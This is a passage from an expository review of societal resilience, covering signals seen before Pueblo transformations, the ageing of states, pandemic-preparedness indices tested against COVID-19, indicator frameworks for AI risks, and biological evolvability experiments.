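This is good evidence that several Pueblo societies became more fragile before they changed, which matches the late conservation phase. It is weaker evidence of a usable warning because, like most early tests on ecosystems, the study lacks a comparison group, in this case societies that carried on as before. The exception is also a problem because the signals were erratic before the last and most dramatic transformation. In the late 1200s, the entire remaining farming population left the Four Corners region during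 a severe climatic downturn. Scheffer and colleagues attribute that departure to outside pressures, including climate.

The Pueblo evidence on the reorganization phase is only suggestive. An earlier hypothesis, which the researchers find plausible, is that the slumps in building were times of exploration, when people spread out and may have tried new places to live and new social forms. That sounds much like the openness the theory predicts, but nobody has measured whether people had more alternatives then than in the boom years.

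*Early Warning Signals of Social Transformation* compares two Pueblo cases. Differences in settlement size grew markedly before a catastrophic transformation at Mesa Verde and before a peaceful one among the Zuni, though they were larger at Mesa Verde. The Zuni were building more inclusive ritual spaces at the time, while Mesa Verde had growing factions and kept some ritual spaces exclusive. With only two cases the result is tentative, but institutions seem to have mattered more to the outcome than the fact that change was coming. In the region that includes Mesa Verde, tree-felling gave no clear warning of the final departure, so whether a warning exists may depend on which remains an archaeologist measures.

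### Do states grow brittle with age?

If conservation makes societies brittle, older states should be more likely to fall than young ones. Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The vulnerability of aging states* with survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how the risk of death changes with age. They studied 324 premodern states spread over five millennia, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*. A state's risk of ending rose steeply for about two centuries after it formed, then levelled off. The pattern was similar in Europe, China and the early civilizations of the Americas.

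If every state had a constant 0.5% chance of ending each year, about 37% would last two centuries, and those survivors would have the same 37% chance of lasting two more. The steep rise in risk that the researchers found rules this out. If instead half of all new states had an annual risk of 2% and the other half 0.2%, the average risk would start at 1.1% but fall to about 0.25% after 200 years, because most of the fragile states would have gone. Such differences lower the average risk over time, so they cannot explain the rise either. They could explain why it stops, since individual states might keep getting more fragile while the weakest drop out of the sample.

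There are two reasons to be cautious about the rise. Kemp (2024) notes in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* that an earlier study of 42 empires found no effect of age. The newer sample is almost eight times larger, which counts in its favour, but the result also depends on how a state and its end are defined. Kemp, who co-wrote the 2023 study, counts a society as a state only if its institutions can function without a charismatic ruler. A dataset built on this definition might leave out a conqueror's realm that broke up at his death, which would make young states look safer than they were.

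In Kemp's data, the end of a state can be a complete collapse, a change of dynasty after a coup, or Rome's move from republic to empire. These events affect people's options very differently, and Kemp wants future versions of the data to separate collapse from a mere change of elite. So although the 2023 study supports the claim that states become more vulnerable during their first two centuries, it does not show that they pass through a cycle, or whether people had more choices after a state ended.

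### Does frequent disturbance help?

Evidence from prehistory gives some support to the idea that small failures protect the whole. The title of a paper by Riris, Silva and colleagues (2024) states its conclusion: *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations*. Similarly, the meta-analysis *Recovery and resilience of tropical forests after disturbance* found that forests regrew faster where disturbances had been more frequent over the long term. The proposed explanation is that repeated disturbance led to adaptations that help forests respond to later disturbances.

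Both findings could arise without an adaptive cycle, either because populations and forests get better at handling frequent shocks or because the ones that handle them badly disappear, leaving the hardier ones to be studied. The forest result also concerns the speed of recovery, which Holling called stability, not resilience. The same meta-analysis notes that other studies have found recovery slowing as disturbance increases, and that modern, human-caused damage is often very unlike natural disturbance. A society with long practice at surviving droughts may therefore be no better prepared for an unfamiliar kind of shock.

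## Adaptive capacity: how it is turned into indicators and how well they predict

Societies also prepare for shocks deliberately, by training epidemiologists, stockpiling medicines and writing emergency plans. Researchers combine such preparations into scores that rank countries. These rankings are easier to compile than Holling's measures because they don't require knowing the equations that govern a society. COVID-19 tested one of the best-known rankings within months of its publication.

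### Four terms and the problem of unused capacity

For a town on a river that floods, vulnerability is the set of background conditions that make a flood harmful, such as houses on low ground and residents too poor to insure them. Coping capacity is whatever helps in the first hours and days, such as boats, rescue crews and a hospital on a hill. Adaptive capacity is the town's ability to adjust over years, for example by studying the river, digging drains and stopping people from building on the floodplain. Transformative capacity would let the townspeople move uphill, or give up farming the valley and make a living another way.

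These capacities can work against each other. Rescue and rebuilding restore the town on its old site, and each new set of houses there makes moving uphill more expensive. In *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) note a similar, more general tension between preserving a system and changing it.

Money, skills and equipment also protect people only when an institution puts them to use. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes adaptation as a cycle in which a society identifies and assesses a risk, works out possible responses, implements some of them and measures the results. It calls the capacity to keep carrying out this cycle "resilience", which in this sense is nearly the same as adaptive capacity. The cycle often fails at implementation. Experts may know what to do while the public and politicians do not,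 institutions may lack the money or skill to act, and countries may fail to coordinate. The paper points out that governments took decades to act against smoking after its harms were widely understood.

The United States had the world's highest preparedness score when COVID-19 arrived. Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023) rank it 41st of 57 high-income countries on age-adjusted deaths in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*. They blame early rules that delayed diagnostic equipment, mixed messages from officials, and control measures that differed from state to state. (Varied responses can also protect a system, which ecologists call response diversity, but they are less useful against a virus that crosses state lines.) The country did have the laboratories and experts that a checklist would count.

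### How to build an index

An index starts with a construct, meaning something nobody can observe directly, such as a country's ability to withstand an epidemic. Its makers then pick indicators they can observe. Suppose they pick two, laboratories per million people and public trust in health officials. These come in different units, so the makers normalize them, usually by placing each country between the worst and the best:

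normalized score = (value − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

If the worst country has no laboratories and the best has 10 per million people, country A, with 9, scores 0.9 and country B, with 5, scores 0.5. On trust, A scores 0.3 and B scores 0.6. The makers must still weight the indicators and choose how to combine them. With equal weights, two common methods of combining the scores rank A and B in opposite orders.

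| Country | Laboratories | Trust | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The arithmetic mean adds the scores and divides by two. The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the square root, so A gets √(0.9 × 0.3) = 0.52. With the arithmetic mean, a gain in laboratories makes up for an equal loss of trust, however little trust remains. The geometric mean penalizes imbalance, and a country with no trust would score zero however good its laboratories were. Which method is better depends on how epidemics work, which can't be determined from the table. If people who distrust officials won't come in for tests, extra laboratories will not help much and the geometric mean is closer to the truth.

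Weights matter as well. On the arithmetic mean, A leads only if laboratories carry more than three sevenths of the weight, or about 43%.

Normalization can also change the order. Suppose a new country with 20 laboratories per million joins the ranking. A's laboratory score falls to 0.45 and B's to 0.25, so their arithmetic means become 0.375 and 0.425. B now ranks above A, although nothing has changed in either country. The geometric mean avoids this problem because halving every laboratory score shrinks every country's result by the same proportion.

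The country index of the Notre Dame Global Adaptation Initiative (ND-GAIN) shows how such choices affect a measure of climate adaptation. Its formula subtracts a vulnerability score from a readiness score, each between 0 and 1, then adds 1 and multiplies by 50. A country with a vulnerability of 0.3 and a readiness of 0.4 scores 55, and so does a country with a vulnerability of 0.5 and a readiness of 0.6. The formula therefore relies on the strong assumption that better institutions offset vulnerability to drought point for point. Rich countries also tend to do well on both scores, so the unadjusted ranking may show little beyond which countries are rich. ND-GAIN also publishes a version adjusted for national income.

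### The Global Health Security Index and COVID-19

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security produced the Global Health Security Index with the Economist Intelligence Unit and published it in October 2019. *Countries’ progress towards Global Health Security (GHS) increased health systems resilience* (Headley, Kim and Tozan, 2025) explains how the index's makers calculated the 2021 version. They normalized 96 sub-indicators, weighted them equally and combined them into 37 indicators, six categories and a total out of 100. Five categories cover prevention, detection, response, the health system and compliance with international norms. The sixth, the "risk environment", covers wider conditions such as inequality, infrastructure and the effectiveness of government. The original version had slightly fewer indicators. Because it was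 published before anyone had heard of COVID-19, the pandemic was a fair test of how well it predicts, and most indices never face such a test. Some later studies use the 2021 scores instead, although Ledesma and colleagues got nearly identical results with both versions.

In the first results, countries that scored higher on the index tended to have more deaths, the opposite of what a measure of preparedness should show. Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, found a correlation of 0.31, on a scale from −1 to 1, between the index and reported COVID-19 deaths per million up to 1 July 2020. After they adjusted for other factors, the index had no significant effect, whereas each extra percentage point of the population aged 65 and over was associated with about 10% more deaths.

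The index did no better at predicting how quickly countries detected their first case. By 20 February 2020, 26 countries outside China had found one. Counting from the end of December, detection typically took 26 days in the "most prepared" countries, 30 in the middle group and 27 in the "least prepared", though that last group had only two countries. The amount of travel from China explained most of the differences in timing.

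These early comparisons were seriously flawed because well-prepared countries count more of their dead and tend to have older populations. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* corrects for each problem in turn. At 300 days after a country's first case, a 10% higher preparedness score was associated with 3% more reported deaths. After correcting for undercounting, it was associated with 7% fewer deaths, and after also correcting for age, 10% fewer. The first two figures were compatible with no relationship, and the third was borderline.

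The correlation between index scores and deaths also changed over time. In the major countries of the European Union plus the United Kingdom, Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found a correlation of 0.52 early in the pandemic, none by the end of 2020, and −0.55 by July 2021. The summer of 2020 was therefore too early to judge the index.

Ledesma and colleagues made the most ambitious case for the index, using data from 183 countries. They divided each country's estimated excess deaths (deaths above the normal number) in 2020 and 2021 by the deaths it would have had if its people had died of COVID-19 at American rates for their age. This adjustment changed the correlation with the index from 0.11 to −0.39, and the association remained after they accounted for national income. They concluded that preparing for pandemics saves lives.

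Their own checks make that conclusion much less secure. Many countries do not record deaths reliably, so researchers have to estimate them with models. Ledesma and colleagues used estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation. When they switched to estimates from the World Health Organization or *The Economist*, which rely more on reported COVID-19 deaths, the link between the index and mortality disappeared. The result therefore depends on which model is right about unrecorded deaths. According to the index's website, GHS Index, some of the researchers came from the Nuclear Threat Initiative. That gives them an interest in the outcome, although they published the checks that weaken their conclusion.

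Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022) had already reached a different answer in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, using data from the same institute. They also corrected for age and under-reporting, but they analysed infection rates separately from the share of infected people who died, and they adjusted for more background conditions, including altitude, air pollution and smoking. Across 177 countries, preparedness indices had no meaningful link with either outcome, but higher trust in government and in other people was linked to fewer infections. If the relationship is causal, raising trust in government everywhere to at least the Danish level would have cut infections by about 13%, and doing the same for people's trust in one another would have cut them by about 40%. Most of the variation in infection rates remained unexplained, so other differences between countries could account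 for part of the apparent effect of people's trust in one another.

*Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) avoids modelled deaths by using only the 59 countries with complete monthly records. Across all 59, higher scores went with fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. When the researchers separated advanced from emerging economies, neither group showed a significant link in most years. Advanced economies averaged 58 points on the index and emerging ones 47, and the emerging economies also had more excess deaths. That difference alone would produce a downward slope across all the countries, even if an extra ten points made no difference between two countries at the same level of development. Smaller groups make real effects harder to detect, and the sample leans towards richer countries, but Jang and colleagues still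 have good reason to treat the index more as a sign of general institutional strength than as a predictor of deaths.

The index may be better at predicting outcomes other than deaths. Headley and colleagues used routine childhood vaccination in 191 countries to see whether health services kept working. Average coverage fell from 86.3% before the pandemic to 82.2% in 2021 in countries that scored below 57, but only from 92.9% to 92.2% in the rest. After allowing for income group and region, they estimated that a score of 57 or more prevented a drop of 0.91 percentage points a year.

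This result is weaker as a prediction because the researchers chose the cutoff of 57 by trying every whole number and taking the lowest at which protection appeared and earlier trends matched. Nineteen of the 22 countries above the cutoff are also high-income. The cutoff needs testing on another emergency before anyone relies on it.

The risk environment is a better predictor than the other categories of the index, though it carries only one sixth of the total weight. In the study by Ledesma and colleagues, it was the only category still linked to fewer deaths under all three sets of estimates, and Jang and colleagues found that it contributed the most to their predictions. On the first set of estimates, the sub-indicator for government effectiveness had a correlation of −0.60 with age-adjusted mortality, which accounts for about 36% of the variation, compared with about 15% for the total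 score. The correlation was only −0.14 for laboratory systems and −0.03 for emergency response operations.

The experts built the index around the responses they expected to work, and they also misjudged border closures. The index gives countries credit for not having restricted trade and travel over disease, but Australia and New Zealand, which had some of the lowest death rates, relied heavily on closing their borders.

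The index has therefore only partly passed the prediction test. Well-governed countries probably did protect their people better, and the index captures some of that. There is much less evidence that the specific preparations it counts helped apart from good governance.

### Indicators for AI risks

Gandhi and colleagues apply the same approach to advanced AI. AI companies test their models for dangerous abilities, but the harm a model does also depends on the society where people use it. A model that helps criminals break into computers is more dangerous in a country whose hospitals run old software. They therefore sort indicators of a country's condition into vulnerability, coping capacity and adaptive capacity, for two kinds of attack that AI might make easier.

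| | Cyberattacks | Chemical and biological attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Share of people online; share of firms reporting incidents | Hospital beds per person; presence of extremist groups |
| Coping capacity | Systems for incident response; speed of installing security patches | Stockpiles of medical countermeasures; training for first responders |
| Adaptive capacity | Training of future security specialists; AI literacy | Screening of orders for synthetic DNA; long-term emergency planning |

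Some of the proxies are loose. For example, the framework's suggested proxy for the number of cybersecurity professionals in a country is its number of users on GitHub, a website where programmers of every kind share code.

The researchers tried the framework on Australia, using public data. Some of the results conflict. The International Telecommunication Union rates Australia a "role model" for cybersecurity, its top tier, but only 15% of Australian government bodies met the required security practices in 2024. The Global Health Security Index ranks the capacity of Australia's healthcare system fifth in the world, but the country has 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people, against an average of 4.6 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The assessment also includes a B− that the AI model Claude gave one national emergency plan after comparing it with a NATO standard.

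Other results are hard to interpret. About 30% of Australian businesses with at least ten employees reported cyber incidents, compared with an OECD average of about 20%. Attackers may hit Australian firms more often, or those firms may be better at noticing attacks. The same ambiguity distorted the early COVID-19 comparisons.

Gandhi and colleagues did not calculate a total score, and they acknowledge that the main obstacle was the lack of a baseline. They had neither defined an ideal level of resilience nor collected matching data for other countries, so they could not say whether Australia's results were good enough. Much of their biological data also comes from the Global Health Security Index, so the doubts about what that index predicts apply here too. The exercise worked better as a checklist, because it identified specific weaknesses that a government could fix without knowing its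 overall rank, such as the lack of any requirement to screen synthetic DNA before sale.

In *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026) extend the framework to companies that deploy AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks with software tools. They drew up 16 indicators of how a company adds to or reduces the resilience of the society around it, including how much agents may do without human approval and whether people can halt them quickly. They then searched 21 public Microsoft documents for 306 keywords and coded 142 relevant passages. Coverage was strongest where resilience fitted Microsoft's products, such as security tools and identity controls for agents. It was weaker where a commitment could be costly, as with emergency shutdown, public incident reporting and remedies for people harmed.

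This pattern is plausible, but it is based on what Microsoft publishes, and the company may do more or less in practice. Simons and colleagues propose checking whether companies with better coverage have fewer or milder incidents. Until someone does this, the company indicators remain untested against outcomes, much as the health index was in October 2019.

Few other AI resilience measures have been tested either. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a scientific assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, ends its chapter on risk management with a section on building societal resilience. As Simons and colleagues summarize it, the benefits of such work spread so widely that each company or government tends to invest too little, and policymakers are still deciding whether to fund it and how to evaluate it. Most of the money is therefore likely to go to protections that also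 benefit whoever pays for them.

### Readiness for threats and freedom to choose

Gandhi and colleagues' framework requires an assessor to name a threat before choosing indicators. Simons and colleagues agree that resilience is always resilience to a given threat, but also write that building it helps people recover from surprises nobody specified. Both statements can be true only if some capacities are useful in almost any emergency. The COVID-19 studies suggest that effective government and public trust may be two of them. A stockpile of antidotes or a DNA screening rule is useful against far fewer threats.

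Preparing for one threat can create another. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted Australian banks, airlines, police and media, costing more than a billion Australian dollars. An indicator based on how many institutions had installed modern security software would have counted the software that caused this disruption as a strength.

A civilization can survive surprises without having a choice of futures. Adaptive capacity was provisionally matched to the ability to move to another known regime, but the indicators for AI risks barely cover that ability. Gandhi and colleagues count transformative capacity as part of adaptive capacity, and their examples of it include AI-enabled cyber defence and early warning systems. These might transform how a government protects itself, but they would not help anyone replace it. The framework also leaves out loss of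 control over AI, because the researchers judged that the definitions needed to assess it were still underdeveloped. The omission is understandable, but loss of control is the threat that bears most directly on whether people will keep making their own decisions.

Bernardi and colleagues' examples of adaptation include rerunning an election after strong evidence of manipulation, requiring human oversight of high-stakes decisions, and giving public agencies the power to remove harmful AI systems from decision-making roles. Each of these protects a later choice. An assessor could turn them into indicators by checking whether a court can order a new election, or whether anyone outside a ministry can switch off the AI system that runs it. Such indicators would do much better on the choice test than a count of hospital beds, but the assessor would still need to check them against practice, since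 a court may have powers its judges never dare to use.

The more general indicators are inconsistent measures of choice. High trust in government probably helps a vaccination campaign, but it can also help a popular leader close the courts. Gandhi and colleagues list democracy among their background indicators, so their framework could register the loss of elections. They also list the government's control of its territory, which a dictator might improve.

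A single score that combines such indicators can fail the lock-in test. Suppose a country scores 0.7 on each of ten equally weighted indicators, one of which is democracy. A ruler abolishes elections, which cuts that score to zero, and uses AI to raise the other nine to 0.8. The arithmetic mean rises from 0.70 to 0.72, so the country appears slightly better prepared even though its people have lost their main way of changing course. The geometric mean would fall to zero, which correctly signals the loss, but only because the democracy indicator is zero, so someone who wanted to know about optionality could have watched that indicator alone.

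## Evolvability: how living things produce usable variation

Indicators of adaptive capacity show how well a country might handle threats already identified, whereas evolvability concerns the production of forms that nobody planned. The cichlid fish of Lake Tanganyika have evolved a wide range of skulls and feeding habits, while horseshoe crabs have changed little since the Jurassic. Pélabon, Agudelo-Cantero and colleagues (2025), in *Evolvability*, argue that explaining such contrasts means explaining the supply of heritable variation as well as how selection acts on it, because selection can only favour forms that exist.

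### What biologists mean by the word

Over a few generations, evolvability is a population's ability to respond to selection using the variation it already has. A breeder who sows seed only from the tallest wheat will get taller wheat next year if the differences in height were partly genetic.

Over longer periods the existing variation runs out, and evolvability becomes the capacity to produce new variants that are not merely harmful. A mutation that kills every embryo carrying it adds nothing that selection could favour. Biologists distinguish variation, the differences that exist now, from variability, the tendency to produce differences. A field of cloned potatoes has almost no genetic variation but may have plenty of variability.

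Some biologists reserve the word "evolvability" for major innovation. Pélabon and colleagues give the examples of sexual reproduction, which opened up new ways of varying by shuffling genes into new combinations, and multicellular life, which did so by allowing cells to specialize.

These abilities need not go together. A genetically diverse herd of cattle may respond quickly to selection for milk, but that is little evidence that its distant descendants could evolve anything as new as a wing. The last definition is the most relevant to a civilization that wants to be able to create regimes nobody has tried, but biologists can measure the first ability far better than the others.

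### Why organisms tolerate random changes and software usually doesn't

An organism's genotype is its genetic makeup, and its phenotype is its observable traits. The genotype-phenotype map is the set of rules by which development turns genotype into phenotype, and much of evolvability depends on these rules.

Ordinary computer code has a fragile map from text to behavior. If a random letter changes in a payroll program, it will probably refer to a variable that doesn't exist, and stop. If a digit changes, the program may run but pay everyone the wrong amount. A random change rarely improves the program, because each part relies on the exact wording of many others.

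The genetic code tolerates more errors. Cells read genes three letters at a time, and the 64 possible triplets specify only 20 amino acids and a stop signal. CTT, CTC, CTA and CTG all specify leucine, so changing the last letter does not change the protein. About a quarter of all single-letter changes to triplets that specify an amino acid are harmless in this way. Many others swap one amino acid for another without changing the protein's shape much.

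Development also makes some changes usable. If a mutation lengthens a bone, the muscles, nerves and blood vessels around it usually grow to fit, so the animal doesn't need a separate mutation for each.

Software doesn't have to be so fragile. Researchers who study evolving programs use special languages in which almost any string of instructions will run, and programs written in them can adapt through random changes. Mutations are just as random in ordinary software, but the special languages differ in how a change to the code affects what the program does.

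### Measuring the short-term response

For a single trait, such as the length of a flower, biologists predict the response to selection with a simple formula:

change in the mean per generation = additive genetic variance × selection gradient

Additive genetic variance is the part of a trait's variation that offspring reliably inherit, whatever other genes they carry. The selection gradient is how steeply reproductive success rises with the trait.

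Biologists compare evolvability across organisms as different in size as flowers and elephants by dividing a trait's additive variance by the square of its mean. If flowers average 20 millimetres in length and the additive variance is 4, the mean-scaled evolvability is 4/20² = 0.01, or 1% per unit of selection. One unit means that a flower 1% longer than average has about 1% more offspring. In ordinary units, this is a gradient of 1/20 = 0.05 per millimetre, so the mean grows by 4 × 0.05 = 0.2 millimetres a generation, which is 1% of 20. At this rate, flowers would double in length in about 70 generations.

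Pélabon and colleagues list medians from 2,656 published estimates, and some of those medians appear below. Heritability, the older measure, is the additive variance divided by the total variance, which includes differences due to food, weather and luck.

| Trait | Mean-scaled evolvability | Generations to double | Heritability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lengths of body parts | 0.10% | 715 | 0.40 |
| Longevity | 0.81% | 86 | 0.11 |
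| Fitness | 1.28% | 54 | 0.02 |
| Behaviour | 1.95% | 36 | 0.26 |
| Fertility | 2.28% | 30 | 0.25 |

Heritability is a poor guide to evolvability. Body lengths have the highest heritability in the table and the lowest evolvability. Fitness has almost no heritability, yet under equally strong selection it would change more than ten times as fast as length. Its heritability is low because luck greatly affects how many offspring an animal leaves, which makes the total variance in fitness huge. Additive genetic variance is then a small share of the total even when it is large compared with the mean.

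Diversity in DNA sequences is another popular proxy for evolvability. It is easy to measure, and conservation programmes mostly try to preserve it, but Pélabon and colleagues report that it tends to be uncorrelated with mean-scaled evolvability. They still recommend preserving it, because doing so reduces inbreeding and nobody has a better general method. An assessor who simply counted the differences between a country's institutions might make the same mistake, because many of those differences could have no effect on what the institutions do.

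Short-term evolvability has some predictive success. In 1953 the palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson looked for a link between how much a population varies and how fast its lineage evolves, and didn't find one. Several later studies have found it over periods of up to hundreds of thousands of years. The link is a correlation and doesn't show the mechanism, but few of the measures borrowed from ecology have had comparable predictive success.

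The formula also has limits. Traits can be correlated. Soybean breeders who try to raise protein and oil content at once find that one falls as the other rises. Evolvability can also change as a trait evolves, so past progress can be a bad guide to how much further the trait can change. When researchers bred zebrafish for heat tolerance, selection for higher tolerance had much less effect than selection for lower tolerance, possibly because the fish were already near a biochemical limit.

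### How robustness can help

Robustness is the degree to which a trait stays the same when its parts change. The biologist Andreas Wagner argued that robustness can limit the evolvability of each individual without limiting that of the population. Robustness and evolvability seem to conflict because, if most mutations have no effect, selection has little to act on and a robust organism ought to evolve slowly.

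Suppose a genome has ten on-off switches, giving 1,024 possible genotypes, and each mutation flips one switch. A phenotype that appears only when all ten switches are off is fragile because any mutation changes it. A population with that phenotype can therefore reach up to ten new phenotypes in one step.

Now suppose that a robust phenotype appears whenever switches 1 and 2 are off, however the other eight are set. 256 genotypes produce this phenotype, and eight of the ten possible mutations leave it unchanged, so each individual is one mutation away from at most two new phenotypes. But over many generations, harmless mutations spread the population across the 256 genotypes, and the effect of flipping switch 1 or 2 may depend on how the other eight are set. Together, the population's members are one mutation away from 512 other genotypes, which could produce as many as 512 new phenotypes.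 *The causes of evolvability and their evolution*, a review of experimental work, describes this benefit as access to "a diversity of mutational neighbourhoods".

The solution depends on the map. If the other eight switches never matter, the robust population can reach only two new phenotypes however far it spreads, and the fragile one can reach more. Pélabon and colleagues note that equally reasonable assumptions about the map can make the relationship between robustness and evolvability positive or negative. Their best guess is that robustness slows evolution in the short run and may speed it up in the long run or in unusually harsh environments.

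Experiments on proteins give the idea some support. Pélabon and colleagues describe one in which bacteria carrying hidden variation in a fluorescent protein evolved towards a new target faster than bacteria without it. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* describes another, in which strong selection on a yellow fluorescent protein made it more robust, and the robust versions then evolved a new colour more quickly. But hidden variation helps only if some of it is useful. When a population of fruit flies shrank sharply, its heritable variation in resistance to drying out increased, but the population did not respond to selection any better.

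By analogy, a robust government might run the same public service in 50 provinces under 50 sets of rules. Citizens would see little difference until conditions changed, when some of those rules might suit the new conditions. A government that ran the service under one set of rules everywhere could look just as robust but have no alternatives already in use.

### Modularity and side effects

One gene often affects several traits (pleiotropy), so a mutation that improves one trait may damage another. Almost all mammals, including giraffes, have seven neck vertebrae, while the number in birds varies widely. A leading explanation is that mutations that change the number in mammals also cause harm elsewhere in the body.

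Modularity reduces this problem by keeping the effects of most mutations within one group of traits. Cichlids have a second set of jaws in the throat, and changes in development allowed its upper and lower parts to move independently. That may be why cichlids evolved such varied ways of feeding.

Modularity can slow adaptation, though. Suppose that ten genes affect only an animal's arms and ten others affect only its legs. If all 20 affected both, mutations in twice as many genes could change each limb. Some of those mutations might lengthen both arms and legs, while others lengthened the arms and shortened the legs, so their effects on the legs could cancel out. The less modular animal could then evolve longer arms faster. Modularity also gives no advantage when the useful change requires arms and legs to lengthen together.

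Computer simulations suggest that modularity could arise when goals change but share the same subproblems. In 2005 Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon evolved simple logic circuits that had to check whether inputs X and Y differed and whether Z and W differed. Every 20 generations the goal switched between reporting that both pairs differed and reporting that at least one did. The circuits evolved separate modules for the two checks, which both goals needed, and adjusted quickly after each switch. Under a constant goal, the circuits that evolved were not modular. In *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (2009), Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues studied the effect in a model simple enough to solve mathematically. They noted that such changing goals can also speed up evolution dramatically.

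This result may be less general than it seems. The 2005 work also tested small neural networks, and at least one attempt to reproduce that part appears to have failed. More importantly, the changing goals always shared the same sub-problems. A module for comparing X and Y doesn't help a circuit with a task that involves no comparison.

### Early losers that won

An experiment with the bacterium *Escherichia coli* shows how an early advantage can close off later ones. In a population that Richard Lenski's laboratory had kept evolving for tens of thousands of generations, one lineage took over some time after generation 1,000. Woods, Barrick and colleagues (2011), in *Second-order selection for evolvability in a large Escherichia coli population*, revived a sample frozen at generation 500, when the future winners still coexisted with lineages that later died out. The future winners were 6.3%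 less fit than those lineages, although the researchers had expected them to be fitter already. The deficit would have driven the future winners extinct in about another 350 generations if it had lasted.

To test whether the winners had just been lucky, Woods and colleagues replayed the contest. They took two clones from the winning side and two from the losing side, started ten populations from each clone, and let all 40 evolve separately for 883 generations. By the end, descendants of the eventual winners were on average 2.1% fitter than descendants of the eventual losers, though some individual comparisons favored the losers' descendants.

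Part of the explanation was a gene called *spoT*, which helps regulate many others. Six of the 20 populations on the winning side evolved mutations in it, and none of the 20 on the losing side did. When the researchers inserted a *spoT* mutation into both kinds of bacteria, it greatly helped the future winners and made no significant difference to the future losers. The losers had an earlier mutation that immediately raised their fitness but removed the benefit of mutations in *spoT*. Mutation rates don't explain the result, since the sequenced descendants of each side had acquired almost the same number of mutations, 16 and 15.

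This is a clear example of a quick gain that uses up a later option. It also shows that early performance can be a poor proxy for long-term success, because ranking the bacteria at generation 500 would have favored the eventual losers. However, the researchers measured evolvability by how fit the descendants became in the same flask, with the same food. The winners could improve more in that one environment, but the experiment didn't test whether they could adapt to a wider range of environments.

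### Selecting lineages for their ability to change

In *Experimental evolution of evolvability*, Barnett, Meister and Rainey (2025) repeatedly switched the goal for lineages of *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, a bacterium that can form a floating mat by producing cellulose. Each lineage had six days to evolve by mutation from a mat-forming type to one that made no cellulose, then three days to evolve back. If a lineage failed, the researchers declared it extinct and replaced it with a copy of a randomly chosen survivor. The experiment had four groups of eight lineages and took three years.

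In two of the groups, lineages with damaged DNA repair took over, and their mutation rates rose about 300-fold and 350-fold across the whole genome. Another group died out when all its lineages failed at the 48th switch. In the last group, which went through 80 switches, the general mutation rate stayed normal, but the rate of one kind of mutation in a single gene rose about 10,000-fold.

That gene had acquired an extra copy of a seven-letter sequence. Because cells read DNA in threes, seven extra letters scramble everything after them and turn the gene off, which makes the bacterium produce cellulose. Cells often miscopy repeated sequences, and dropping the extra copy makes the gene work again. So does adding two more, which brings the total to 21 extra letters, a multiple of three. The bacteria had in effect evolved a switch. After these mutations became common, extinctions fell from 26%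 to 10% of lineages at each step.

Barnett and colleagues then started 32 lineages from a bacterium with one extra copy, cut the population size by a factor of 30 and allowed only 24 hours per switch. Every lineage that made the first switch by losing its extra copy failed the next one. The survivors had added copies, as many as 16, which made switching even faster.

*Synthetic Approaches* describes this work as proof that evolvability can evolve under selection. The work does prove that this can happen, but the special switch appeared in only one of four groups, and Barnett and colleagues call their own regime "contrived". They expect similar conditions in disease-causing bacteria, which must keep changing their surfaces to escape the immune system and do carry many such switches.

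The bacteria also evolved to switch between two states that they had needed dozens of times before. A society can build something similar for recurring problems, such as emergency budget rules for recessions or a reserve force that it calls up and disbands. Neither would necessarily help with a new kind of problem. Bacteria with the switch did pick up extra mutations more often, in 21% of the relevant transitions compared with 6%, and some of these mutations helped them in other ways. Barnett and colleagues suggest that bacteria that switch early have more time to adapt to everything else.

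### Is evolvability an adaptation or a by-product?

Organisms clearly differ in evolvability, but biologists disagree about how often selection has favoured evolvability itself. Selection acts on present advantages, and the benefits of evolvability come later. Multicellular bodies made many later innovations possible, for example, but they probably spread because of more immediate advantages.

Jeremy Draghi and Günter Wagner answered the main objections in *Evolution of Evolvability in a Developmental Model* (2008), including the charge that selection can't favor a trait for its future benefits. They pointed out that past environments often resemble later ones, so a lineage shaped by past changes may be ready for the next. How often this happens is an empirical question.

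Critics also argued that selection for evolvability would need competition between whole populations, which is usually weak. Draghi and Wagner replied with an equation for two types in one asexual population, where p and q are their shares and m₁ and m₂ their average fitness:

dp/dt = pq(m₁ − m₂)

If the first type improves faster, m₁ rises above m₂ and that type's share grows. With equal shares and a fitness gap of 0.02, it gains half a percentage point per generation. This can happen without competition between populations, but the more evolvable type must survive long enough to improve, as the *E. coli* winners narrowly did.

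Sexual reproduction is a more serious difficulty. A gene that raises the mutation rate may help create a useful mutation, but sex soon separates the two, leaving the gene with the harmful mutations it causes elsewhere. Draghi and Wagner accept that this may be decisive against genes that raise mutation rates in general, but they argue that it matters less for genes that alter development, because a useful mutation may work only when such a gene is present.

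To test this, they simulated populations of 600 organisms with two traits and two genes, and moved the ideal combination of traits every 1,000 generations for a million generations. Populations usually came to have genes that pushed the traits in very different directions, so mutations could produce a wide range of forms. This happened with and without sex, as long as mutations altering the direction of a gene's effect were much rarer than those altering its size. It did not happen when the ideal combination stayed fixed. More evolvable mutants were more likely to take over a population, but such types became common mainly because less evolvable mutants could not easily displace them once they were established.

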